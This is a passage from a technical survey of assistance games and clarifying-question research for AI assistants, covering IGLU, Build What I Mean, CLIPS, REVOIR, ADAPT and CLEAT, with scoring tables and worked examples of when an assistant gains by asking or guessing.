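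In *IGLU 2022*, their plan for the second competition, Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022) explain that the 2021 scoring favoured random behaviour because it counted each program's best moment in an episode. They decided to score only the final structure, and they replaced the simulator with a simpler one that ran 85 times as fast. Still, their baseline, which was given the target structure, completed only 25% of structures after a billion steps of training. IGLU's building scores therefore partly reflect how hard it is to steer a character and place blocks, tasks that Szlam and colleagues would have left to a script.

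### How IGLU collected its questions

Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *IDAT*, describe two datasets. For the smaller one, people took turns as architect and builder until they had finished a given structure. It has 127 completed games, 811 instructions and 126 clarifying questions. (The report on the 2021 competition gives 47 completed games and 871 utterances, with the same number of questions.)

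Full games were slow to collect, so the larger dataset uses a shorter procedure:

1. An annotator receives a partly built structure and adds whatever they like for one minute.
2. The same annotator writes an instruction that should let someone else repeat the work.
3. A second annotator reads the instruction and either carries it out or marks it as unclear and writes a question.

This produced 8,136 instructions, of which annotators marked 1,056 (13%) as unclear. Most of their questions are about colour, direction, the number of blocks or which blocks to change. In one example from *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (2023), an annotator told to place four blocks east of the highest block asked, "Which color blocks?" In another, an annotator told to destroy the three stacked red blocks on the east side asked which three, because there were four.

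The 2022 competition scored asking and building separately.

| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an instruction needs a question | Macro F1 | 0.76 (average of the top three teams) |
| Rank a pool of annotators' questions for an unclear instruction | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.58 (average of the top three teams) |
| Build the structure | F1 on the blocks to add or remove | 0.254 (best), 0.178 (another leading entry), 0.150 (organisers' baseline) |

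F1 combines the share of a program's positive decisions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for clear and unclear instructions. A program that never asked would classify 87% of the test instructions correctly but have a macro F1 of only 0.47. Mean reciprocal rank averages a score that is 1 if the correct question is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on.

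Mohanty and colleagues also had people try pairs of the building agents in 45 sessions. Participants' comments show that no agent completed the tasks or met their expectations. The researchers see some agreement between people's preferences and the F1 scores. The agent with the best F1 won most often (57% of its comparisons), but the baseline, which had the worst F1, won 54% and the remaining agent won 41%.

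### What a match with the annotator leaves out

In IGLU's when-to-ask score, the annotator's decision counts as the right answer. But when Mohanty and colleagues had three annotators judge the same 100 instructions, the annotators' agreement was only "fair" on a standard scale, so a program marked wrong might have been marked right if a different annotator had judged the instruction.

The annotators also had no reason to weigh the benefit of an answer against the trouble of asking. The procedure ends with the question, so nobody answers it or builds from the answer. The score therefore doesn't measure whether asking would have prevented a ruined structure or changed nothing.

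Suppose a builder earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for each question, which always gets a correct answer. The table shows three instructions and what an annotator might have done with each.

| Instruction | Chance that the best guess is right | Annotator's decision | Expected points from building | Expected points from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the colour, but all nearby blocks are blue | 90% | Asks | 8 | 5 |
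| Omits the length of a row | 50% | Builds | 0 | 5 |
| Omits nothing important | 95% | Builds | 9 | 5 |

A program that copies the annotator matches every decision and has an expected score of 14 points. A program that makes the better choice each time has an expected score of 22 points but matches the annotator only a third of the time. Training the second program on the annotators' decisions would make it worse.

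Scoring the question separately doesn't solve the problem, because annotators often ask different questions about the same instruction. A useful question can also count as a mistake because it was written for a different instruction.

IGLU's data could support a better test, which would compare what the builder makes with and without an answer to its question. A simulated architect could answer by consulting the first annotator's finished structure, which is on record. The competition's results don't include this comparison, and its separate scores for asking and building don't measure how an answer affects the build.

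### Whether language models ask or guess

Before large language models became the standard approach to this kind of task, *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (2022) trained a builder on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus to choose between acting and asking, but choosing when to ask remained difficult. *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents* (2024) found that language models could already ask and answer questions and built well compared with earlier specialised programs.

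In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) compared language models with the people in 100 of the corpus's dialogues. They stopped each dialogue where the human builder had asked a question, or where annotators had found a phrase that could refer to more than one thing, and had the models continue from there.

The human builders asked often, but almost never about ambiguous phrases. They tended to act first and then check with a question such as "like that?" In one dialogue, the architect referred to "the previous one". The builder guessed wrong, fixed the mistake after a correction, and only then asked for confirmation. A language model at the same point asked which of two places the architect meant. The best model, Llama 3.3, asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to objects or places, while the human builders asked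 about none.

This doesn't show that the models were better judges of when to ask, because Madge and colleagues had instructed them to include a question whenever an instruction was potentially unclear. The researchers also tested the models only at points where a question was plausible, so the results don't show how often the models would ask a question when the instruction was clear. Madge and colleagues say they did not measure whether the questions were useful. The human builders may well have been sensible to act first, because the architect was watching and a misplaced block is easy to remove.

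In *MineCEraft* (2026), a construction test for language models, the system prompt forbids the builder to ask questions and instructs it to start building immediately. *CRAFT* (2026) lets its builder request clarification instead of placing or removing a block, but also gives it a list of moves already checked against the target. The list makes it easier to study whether the players giving directions communicate well, but harder to tell whether the builder could have worked out the target itself.

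### Build What I Mean

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Build What I Mean, a building benchmark that scores questions by their effect on the result. A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The builder can ask one question per structure, which loses 5 points. The question is answered by a language model that can see the target structure.

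Two simulated speakers each give 20 instructions, 12 of which omit a colour or a number of blocks. "Pragmatic Pia" leaves out a detail only when the context supplies it, for example when a new stack should be the same height as the last one. "Literal Lisa" leaves details out carelessly, and the context gives the right answer in only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. The builder sees the correct structure after every attempt, so it can learn that only Pia is reliable.

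The table shows averages per session of 40 instructions. Bila and colleagues report the number of questions and the accuracy for the three models. The points, and all figures for the three imaginary builders, follow from the rules.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
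| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never asks, follows the context, makes no other mistakes | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every omission, makes no mistakes | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa, makes no mistakes | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT-5.1 guessed and the other two models asked, but none treated the two speakers very differently. Gemini built many more correct structures than GPT-5.1 but earned fewer points, because it lost almost 60 points per session by asking Pia unnecessary questions. The figures appear to come from only four sessions per model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

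The models had some of the information they needed to decide when to ask. In a separate experiment without questions, they rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, the largest gap among the three models. Yet GPT-5.1 never asked Lisa a question when it could. In a pilot with no penalty for questions, the models asked about almost every omission, so the penalty does affect how often they ask.

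People who did a similar task asked Lisa questions on 37% of trials and Pia on 28%, counting only the half of participants who asked at least one question. They lost no points for asking and got no answers, so the result shows that people noticed the difference between the speakers, but not that they would choose well when to ask if asking lost them points.

Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026), in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, built a more accurate system for the same benchmark. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, chooses each block's colour and horizontal position, and ordinary code works out the height. The same method also raised F1 from 0.723 to 0.798 on 500 IGLU tasks, without any questions. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.254 from 2022, because the language model only had to list blocks, not steer a character.

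On Build What I Mean, the system got 94.6% of structures right, against 76.7% when the researchers disabled its questions. The gain in points was much smaller because each question deducts 5 points. The complete system scored 947 over 160 instructions, which implies about 96 questions, one for each omission. Without questions, an accuracy of 76.7% gives about 854 points, so each question added a net of only about one point on average.

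Bila and colleagues describe the answers to the builder's questions as consistently correct, but Whitten and colleagues traced 57 failures in 1,920 rounds to wrong answers about colour. When the builder asked a vague question about the number of blocks in a stack, the simulated architect answered wrongly 23% of the time because the question didn't make clear which stack the builder meant. At that error rate, asking is worth 0.4 points on average, while guessing the missing number, which the system does correctly about 65% of the time, is worth 3. The researchers fixed this by having the builder mention the stack's colour.

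Whitten and colleagues calculate that asking scores better on average than guessing when a guess is less than 75% likely to be right. A guess at a missing number is 65% likely to be right, so their system always asks for the number if it has a question left. But the 65% is an average over two speakers. Following the context is always right when Pia omits a number and right a third of the time when Lisa does, which averages 67%. A builder that kept separate estimates for the two would stop asking Pia and save up to 240 points over the 160 instructions, more than twice what the questions currently add.

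## Language tasks in which every question has a cost

The builders in Build What I Mean had to use words and earlier structures to work out what a speaker wanted. A person working alongside an assistant also gives it evidence through their actions. If someone carries a full tray towards a closed door and says "could you get that?", the direction they are walking shows that "that" means the door.

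### Inferring a goal from words and actions

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) present CLIPS, an assistant that treats a human's instructions and actions as evidence about the same hidden goal. In their assistance game, the human can speak as well as act. The assistant can't reply, so the game tests goal inference but not question-asking.

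CLIPS assumes that the human behaves as follows:

1. The human plans for both players, choosing pairs of actions by the Boltzmann formula.
2. The human carries out their own part of the plan and expects the assistant to do the rest.
3. Now and then, the human picks a few important steps to mention, such as the assistant handing over a particular key.
4. The human puts those steps into words, for instance by asking for "the red key".

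A language model estimates how likely each wording is in step 4. The assistant can then reason backwards from what it sees and hears. In simplified form, its update is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(action | θ) · P(words | θ).

Suppose the human wants one of three gems, all equally likely at first. The human starts walking and asks for a key. The table shows how likely each piece of evidence is under each goal, and the resulting beliefs.

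| Goal | Likelihood of the walk | Likelihood of the words | Belief from the walk alone | Belief from the words alone | Belief from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red gem | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Yellow gem | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Blue gem | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Neither the walk nor the words would tell the assistant which gem to help with, but together they point clearly to the yellow one.

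The assistant must exclude its own actions from this update. The human's plan includes actions for the assistant, so if the assistant treated its own inaction as evidence, it would conclude that the human wants something that needs no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS in two environments. In Doors, Keys & Gems, a human and a robot cross a grid to reach one of four gems, and locked doors open only with a key of the same colour. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, the human wants one of 6 to 12 jobs done. In one problem, the human puts out three plates and asks for forks and knives without saying how many. The researchers wrote 30 problems for the grid and 25 for the household.

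They compared CLIPS with versions of it that used only the words or only the actions, and with a literal assistant that carried out whatever action fitted the words. In the grid, they also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. The plan lengths in the table are relative to CLIPS.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal, grid | Plan length, grid | Probability given to the true goal, household | Plan length, household |
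|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal assistant | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – | – | – |

No method could reach 1.00, because some problems leave several goals possible. The 100 human raters each judged 15 of the grid problems. CLIPS's beliefs had a correlation of 0.93 with the raters' average judgement, compared with 0.85 for a typical rater.

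This is good evidence that CLIPS interprets such scenes much as people do. It is weaker evidence that CLIPS can help people, because the raters only watched. In the helping tests, the partner was a simulated human who followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes. There were also few enough goals for the assistant to check every one. GPT-4V is an old model, so its poor result is little evidence about current models.

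CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals it hasn't ruled out. When the human asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to two gems rather than the one that leads to a single gem. But its cost estimates assume that the true goal will be known from the next step onwards, so they would show no benefit from asking a question even if CLIPS could ask one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left question-asking to future work, and Zhi-Xuan later helped to develop an assistant that can ask questions.

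### A conversation as an assistance game

That assistant is REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define a conversational assistance game for it, in which the state consists of the outside world and everything the two players have said. The goal θ is a description in ordinary language of what the user means. The shared reward is

R = G(s, θ) − C(a_H, a_R).

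G is the value of the final result and counts only when the conversation ends. C is the cost to the user of reading questions, writing answers and dealing with wrong actions. The user can set C, and the assistant knows it.

The user speaks first, then the players take turns. In one version of the game, the assistant's first answer or action ends the conversation. In the other, the user can accept it or send a correction. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, earlier work on clarifying questions generally considered only the first version.

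No program can list every possible meaning of a request, so REVOIR works with a small set of guesses:

1. A language model proposes different readings of the request, five in the question-answering test.
2. The model scores each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits everything the user has said.
3. REVOIR scales the scores so that they add up to 1 and uses them as its belief.
4. After each reply, the model can keep, drop or replace readings, and then scores them again.

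The researchers avoided the obvious alternative, the probability that the language model gives to the user's exact words, because typos and message length can change that probability without changing the meaning.

The scores only roughly approximate a Bayesian update. For example, if one reading scores 10 and the other four get a neutral 5, the best reading has a weight of only 0.33. One advantage over the exact update is that REVOIR can add a reading it overlooked if the user's reply suggests one. In the exact update, a goal that starts at zero probability stays there.

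### The values of asking and acting

Let R_act(b) be the reward REVOIR expects from acting on belief b, averaged over its guesses, minus the cost to the user of reading the answer. The two options are then worth

V_ask(b) = E[V_act(b′)] − C(question) − C(answer)

V_act(b) = R_act(b) + E[R_act(b″) − C(correction)],

where b′ is the belief after the user answers a question and b″ is the belief after a correction. The last term of V_act is zero if the user accepts the result or has no chance to correct it. REVOIR asks if V_ask is greater than V_act, and otherwise acts.

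In the question-answering test, REVOIR estimates V_ask by writing five candidate questions. A language model answers each one as the user would under each of the five readings. After each reply, REVOIR updates its belief, drafts a new final answer and scores it. It therefore simulates 25 exchanges each time it considers asking a real question.

Suppose a user asks who was king of England in 1688. James II was king until December, when William III replaced him. If REVOIR gives the earlier period a weight of 0.6, answering "James II" is worth 0.6. Asking which period the user means is worth 1 minus the cost of the exchange, so asking is better when that cost is below 0.4. Asking whether the user means January or March would also reduce uncertainty, but it has no value because James was king in both months.

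REVOIR looks only one step ahead, valuing each question as if it had to act right after the answer. It can ask several questions in a row, but only if each seems worthwhile by itself. Suppose an assistant faces four equally likely goals, and two yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. The right action earns 10, a wrong one loses 10, doing nothing earns 0 and each question costs 1. After one answer, two goals remain, so a guess is worth 0 on average. A one-step planner therefore values the first question at −1 and does nothing, even though asking both questions and then acting would earn 8.

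### When a correction is cheaper than a question

In the basic ask-or-guess calculation, guessing can be better than asking when mistakes are easy to fix. If the assistant guesses correctly with probability p and the user can undo a wrong action at a cost of k, acting first has an expected cost of (1 − p)k, compared with c for asking. With p = 0.6 and c = 1, the assistant should act if k = 2 and ask if k = 3, and the options are equal at k = 2.5.

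Corrections are less attractive if they reveal less than an answer would, or if the user doesn't notice the mistake. The last two rows of the table add these complications, again with p = 0.6 and c = 1. An unnoticed mistake means losing 10 instead of earning 10, a difference of 20.

| Situation | Expected cost of acting first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The user undoes a wrong action at k = 2 and explains | 0.8 | Act |
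| The user undoes a wrong action at k = 3 and explains | 1.2 | Ask |
| k = 2, but the user only says "wrong", and four other goals are equally likely | 2.0 | Ask |
| k = 2, and the user notices 90% of wrong actions | 1.5 | Ask |

In the last case, acting first is better only if the user notices more than 97% of wrong actions. An assistant that relies on corrections therefore needs an attentive user, unless its mistakes are harmless.

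REVOIR's model of corrections is simpler. It assumes that a correction explains what the user meant, and it estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely reading. This estimate is the same for a narrow answer as for one that covers several readings, although the user is less likely to correct the broader answer.

### Ambiguous questions

For the first test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned an existing dataset, *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), into a conversational assistance game. The dataset pairs each ambiguous question, including the one about 1688, with several "conditions" under which different answers are right. In the game, one condition serves as the user's hidden goal. The original release had 200 questions, and the edition used to test REVOIR has 2,000. GPT-4o drafted the conditions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and human annotators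 checked them. Because a language model drafted the conditions, another language model may guess them more easily than it would guess real users' intentions.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given the true condition, answers questions in one sentence, and replies that a question is irrelevant if the condition doesn't settle it. In the version with corrections, it also accepts or rejects each of the assistant's answers. If it rejects one, it clarifies the original question without giving away the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini also scores the final answer from 0 to 1.

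The researchers compared REVOIR with these methods:

- *Information gain* is REVOIR with a different objective. It values an answer by how much certainty it adds, and still subtracts the cost of messages.
- *Entropy threshold* uses the same kind of belief but keeps asking until its uncertainty falls below a fixed level.
- *ReAct* is a common way to prompt a language model, which here writes a sentence of reasoning and then either asks or answers.
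- *ReAct with 20 samples* generates 20 such responses, lets the majority decide whether to ask, and picks the best response of that kind.

REVOIR and information gain each have a word budget, and messages within it carry no penalty. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model. The column for questions and corrections lists the number of questions first.

| Method | Questions, first answer final | Correctness | Questions + corrections | Correctness with corrections |
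|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
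| ReAct with 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 6.5 + 0.7 | 0.552 |

A model that already had the right answer and reworded it scored 0.619, so asking questions could be expected to add at most about 0.12. With its smallest budget, REVOIR gained a third of that from two questions.

REVOIR's main advantage here is that it asks fewer questions. Plain ReAct was about as accurate, but it asked twice as many questions when the first answer was final. However, REVOIR used more computation, processing four to eight times as much text as plain ReAct. ReAct with 20 samples scored higher than REVOIR when the answer was final, but processed over three times as much text as REVOIR with its largest budget.

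Nguyen-Hien and colleagues combine the two measures by subtracting α points of correctness for each question or correction. When the first answer is final, they find that REVOIR does best once α exceeds 0.008. Their comparison seems to omit the option of never asking. Based on the figures in the table, answering immediately scores higher than REVOIR at its smallest budget once α exceeds about 0.022, roughly a sixth of the total possible gain. A smaller budget might make REVOIR competitive again, but the researchers don't report one.

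It is also unclear how REVOIR's budget works. The paper describes it as a limit on each message, with a minimum of 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Few questions or one-sentence answers are that long, so most should have fit within the limit. Yet REVOIR asked almost three times as many questions when the budget was four times as large, which would make more sense if the limit applied to the total words in the conversation.

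With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR was more accurate than every version of ReAct when the first answer was final. Information gain and the entropy threshold were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as it did.

REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were allowed, as the theory predicts. With the 8B model, its average over seven budgets went from 4.2 questions to 2.0 questions and 1.3 corrections. The total number of questions and corrections rose for every other interactive method, and rose slightly for REVOIR at the smallest budget, from 1.9 to 2.2. This is the clearest evidence so far that an assistant can treat corrections as a substitute for questions. But a wrong answer to a factual question only wastes the user's time, so the test covers the easiest case for acting before asking.

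### Models that reason more and ask less

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions. Its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers conclude that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they have understood the question.

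An assistant that asks less can still do well, because it can cover several readings of a question in one answer. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions. With more than minimal reasoning allowed, the model's immediate answers scored higher than any method that asked questions.

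The scoring partly explains this, because it doesn't penalise long answers that cover unwanted readings if they stay on topic. Still, a user might well prefer three short lines covering the possible films to a question about which one they meant. REVOIR could in principle choose such an answer, because it scores each draft against all its guesses. Covering several readings works less well for an assistant that has to cook one breakfast or book one flight.

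### How realistic are the simulated users?

In the question-answering test, REVOIR imagines its users with a different language model and different prompts from those of the actual simulator.

The researchers also tested an inattentive user who, one time in five, gave a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal model didn't include this behaviour. When the first answer was final, REVOIR remained the most accurate method with both Llama models. When the user could correct the first answer, REVOIR with the 8B model scored within 0.004 of the information gain method while asking about half as many questions. When the user dismissed up to 90% of questions, REVOIR and information gain largely maintained their performance, while ReAct got worse.

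The inattentive user is a fairly gentle test of tolerance for inconsistent behaviour. Its dismissive replies contain no false information, and a language model can easily recognise them as unhelpful. Confident wrong answers can do more damage. The simulated architect in Build What I Mean sometimes gave them, but the inattentive user never does.

People checked the simulator by reading logged conversations and judging whether they would have accepted the final answer. Their verdicts matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 cases. This is weak evidence that the simulator judges answers as people do, because people accepted 74 of the 89 answers, so a simulator that accepted everything would have matched them slightly more often.

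| | Simulator accepted | Simulator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 64 | 10 |
| People rejected | 7 | 8 |

The simulator was reliable when it accepted an answer, but human readers agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Six of the other ten answers looked satisfactory to the readers even though they conflicted with what the user was supposed to mean. Like real users, the readers didn't have the correct answer. Some real users would therefore miss mistakes that the simulator corrects, so acting first is riskier than the test suggests.

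The readers also compared pairs of final answers. They saw no difference in 39 of 96 comparisons, and in the other 57 they agreed with the automatic score 41 times. No person has yet had a conversation with REVOIR in a published test. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call such a test an important next step.

### Household preferences

The second test comes from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), in which an assistant does household tasks for people whose preferences it doesn't know. In the version for REVOIR, the assistant makes breakfast in a text-based kitchen with more than 230 objects. The user might want non-dairy milk or expect drinks to come first. The score is the share of relevant preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. There are 16 simulated users and eight tasks.

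Patel and colleagues also proposed a training method called Reflection-DPO, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher that has access to the user's preferences. When the student lacks the information to predict what the teacher would do, it can learn to ask for that information instead. The trained model scored 6.1 percentage points higher than a prompted model on users it had not trained with.

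The table shows results for such unseen users, all with Llama-3.1-70B. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues copied the figures for the other methods from the ADAPT paper.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples, whole profiles | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, no examples, separate preferences | 49.5% | 2.2 |
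| REVOIR, with examples, separate preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Teacher that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

With the seen users' full preference profiles in its prompt as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for unseen users and 59% for seen ones. The fine-tuned policy satisfied 43% and 44%, and REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The 56% is the more meaningful figure because REVOIR's prompt already contained the right profile for each seen user.

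How REVOIR represents its belief matters a great deal. In one version, each guess is a complete profile of the user. In another, REVOIR keeps a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences, much as AssistanceZero predicts each block of a house separately. Suppose REVOIR assigns 0.9 to buttered toast, 0.5 to non-dairy milk and 0.2 to hot sauce. A breakfast that satisfies only the first two has an expected score of (0.9 + 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.88. The answer to a question about milk changes only one probability, so REVOIR doesn't have to update a whole profile.

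Without examples, and with the same rule for deciding when to ask, changing from whole profiles to separate preferences raised REVOIR's score from 33% to 49.5%. With whole profiles, REVOIR did no better than ReAct, so much of its lead comes from a better belief about the user's preferences. The researchers didn't test information gain or an entropy threshold in ADAPT, so we can't tell how much REVOIR's decision rule contributed.

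REVOIR may also have stopped asking too early. It stopped after two questions, when it was still almost ten percentage points behind the teacher. The penalty was only 0.05 points per question, or one point for 20 questions. Either its one-step estimates missed the benefit of further questions, or it couldn't have made good use of the answers. The model that always asked got 22 answers and scored only 51%.

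The simulated user in ADAPT is less independent of REVOIR than the one in the first test. The same Llama model simulates the user and runs all of REVOIR's components, and the prompt REVOIR uses to predict a user's answers is almost identical to the simulator's. REVOIR can therefore predict this user's phrasing and interpretations better than it could a person's. The simulated user also never corrects the finished breakfast, so ADAPT does not test whether corrections can replace questions.

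ADAPT originally let an assistant alternate between asking and cooking. REVOIR's one-step calculation can't easily handle that, so the researchers had the assistant ask all its questions first and then cook without further information. This is essentially the two-phase arrangement that Shah and colleagues identified with reward learning. REVOIR still did better than methods that could ask while they cooked. This result supports the value of reasoning carefully about questions, but not the claim that an assistant gains from learning and acting at the same time.

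### Learning which questions help

REVOIR calculates the value of a question from scratch each time. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an assistant to predict that value from experience. In their example, an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline should ask when the user needs to arrive, not which airline they prefer.

The standard value of information assumes that whoever receives an answer will make the best possible use of it. A small language model may ignore the answer or misunderstand it. Huang and colleagues therefore measure what a question adds for the particular agent that asks it:

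g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h).

Here h is the conversation so far, and z is a piece of information the agent could ask for, such as a budget. Q is the average result if the agent first asks about z, and V is the average result if it continues as it normally would, which may include asking questions.

CLEAT estimates g by restarting a simulated conversation several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal:

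1. In some runs, the agent asks about z and then continues.
2. In the others, it continues without that extra question.
3. The difference between the average results is the measured value of asking about z.
4. A small model called the controller learns to predict this difference, while the agent learns from the same results how to do the task better.

Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four runs with the question and two of four without it, so the question is worth 0.25. If training teaches the agent to succeed every time it has the answer, the value rises to 0.5. If the agent learns to succeed without the answer in three of four runs, the value falls to zero. The controller therefore needs new measurements of the question's value as the agent improves. In use, it picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

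Huang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in ten settings from four benchmarks, all with simulated users. They compared it with a baseline called VoI-Gate, which estimates the expected benefit of a question and asks the question when that benefit exceeds a tuned threshold. The table shows success or accuracy in five of the settings. Telepathy was held out of training. IN3 tests whether the agent recognises an incomplete instruction, and AskMind consists of requests with missing information.

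| Method | Travel | Telepathy | Airline service | IN3 | AskMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.7% | 49.1% | 23.8% | 65.7% | 38.7% |
| VoI-Gate | 49.2% | 39.0% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 44.6% |
| Trained on results alone | 42.3% | 54.9% | 24.3% | 66.1% | 39.7% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 57.7% | 35.0% | 84.0% | 48.4% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings, although some of its leads over the best alternative were smaller than the variation between training runs. VoI-Gate improved on the untrained model in eight of the ten settings without training the model on the task. In Telepathy, VoI-Gate was ten points worse than the untrained model, so a value-of-information rule can reduce performance when its estimates are poor.

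These results don't show that learning the value of a question is better than REVOIR's calculation. Huang and colleagues didn't test REVOIR, and VoI-Gate adapts a different method. Unlike VoI-Gate, CLEAT also trains the agent to do the task. In Travel, the trained agent scored 59.5% even without the controller choosing its questions, so most of the improvement came from training.

Comparisons within CLEAT better isolate the role of question values. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings. Using information gain to choose which questions the agent practised did worse than CLEAT's measure in all six settings, and in two of them it did worse than practising without such guidance. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

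CLEAT and REVOIR suit different situations. REVOIR needs no training and lets each user set the penalty for asking a question, but it relies on a language model to simulate the user's answers and estimate the quality of the result. CLEAT learns from the benchmark's actual scores and can ask questions without first simulating conversations. However, it can only choose questions from a fixed menu, and its training depends on replaying the same conversation with the same hidden goal. A simulator can do this easily, but a real person can't return to the point before the assistant asked a question.

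## What the testbeds' scores reward and how far they can be compared

The assistants described so far played different games with different partners, and researchers scored them differently. The table lists the main environments with one result from each.

| Environment | Possible goals | Who plays the human | Can the assistant ask in words? | Does the human err? | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
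| Doorman game (Fern and colleagues) | A handful | 12 students | No | Yes | 25% of actions saved by opening doors at random | 55% saved |
| Cooking game (Malik and colleagues) | A few recipes | Program | No | In some tests | Right dish in as few as half of games | Every game |
| Fruit collecting (Woodward and colleagues) | A few kinds of fruit | 10 people | No | Yes | 3.8 points alone | 4.2 points |
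| Assistive bandit (Chan and colleagues) | Payout rates of four arms | Program | No | Yes, it is still learning | Human alone | 0.71 points worse to 3.75 better |
| Day trip (De Peuter and Kaski) | Tastes in 20 topics | Program | No, but it can recommend | Yes, about half the time from anchoring | Inferring the reward, then automating | Ahead after 18 decisions |
| Overcooked (Carroll and colleagues) | One, known to both | 60 people | No | Yes | Assistant trained with copies of itself | Significantly higher (p = 0.01) |
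| Minecraft house building (Laidlaw and colleagues) | About 10^400 | Program, then 16 people | No | Yes | 245 actions by the simulated human alone | 179 actions |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | 4 | Program | No, but the human can speak | Occasionally | True goal given 0.55 from words alone | 0.74 |
| IGLU 2022 | Block structures | Recorded annotators | Yes, but nobody answers | 13% of instructions are unclear | F1 of 0.150 | 0.254 |
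| Build What I Mean (Bila and colleagues) | Block structures | Language model | Yes | It omits details | 240 points for a perfect guesser | 225 points |
| Ambiguous questions (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues) | Several readings per question | Language model | Yes | In one test | 0.495 when answering immediately | 0.537 |
| Making breakfast (Patel and colleagues) | 16 users' preferences | Language model | Yes | No | 28.6% of preferences met without asking | 56.0% |

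The results in the last column have no common unit. We can partly compare them by calculating how much of the possible improvement each assistant achieved, where 0% is no help (or no questions) and 100% is an assistant that knows the goal. The doorman assistant achieved 71%, while REVOIR achieved 74% on the breakfast task and 34% on ambiguous questions. These percentages still depend on the tasks as much as on the assistants. The main Minecraft results don't include an assistant that could see the blueprint, so we can't calculate a percentage from them for the 66 actions that AssistanceZero saved.

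The number of goals in a game is a poor guide to its difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues fairly describe the goals in earlier games, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, as unrealistic, but a game with few goals can still be hard. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game, an assistant can fail even when there are only two goals.

Real people played in four of the environments in the table, but the assistant could not ask them anything in words. In the environments where it can ask questions, either a program answers or nobody does.

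### PACT and the rising price of a question

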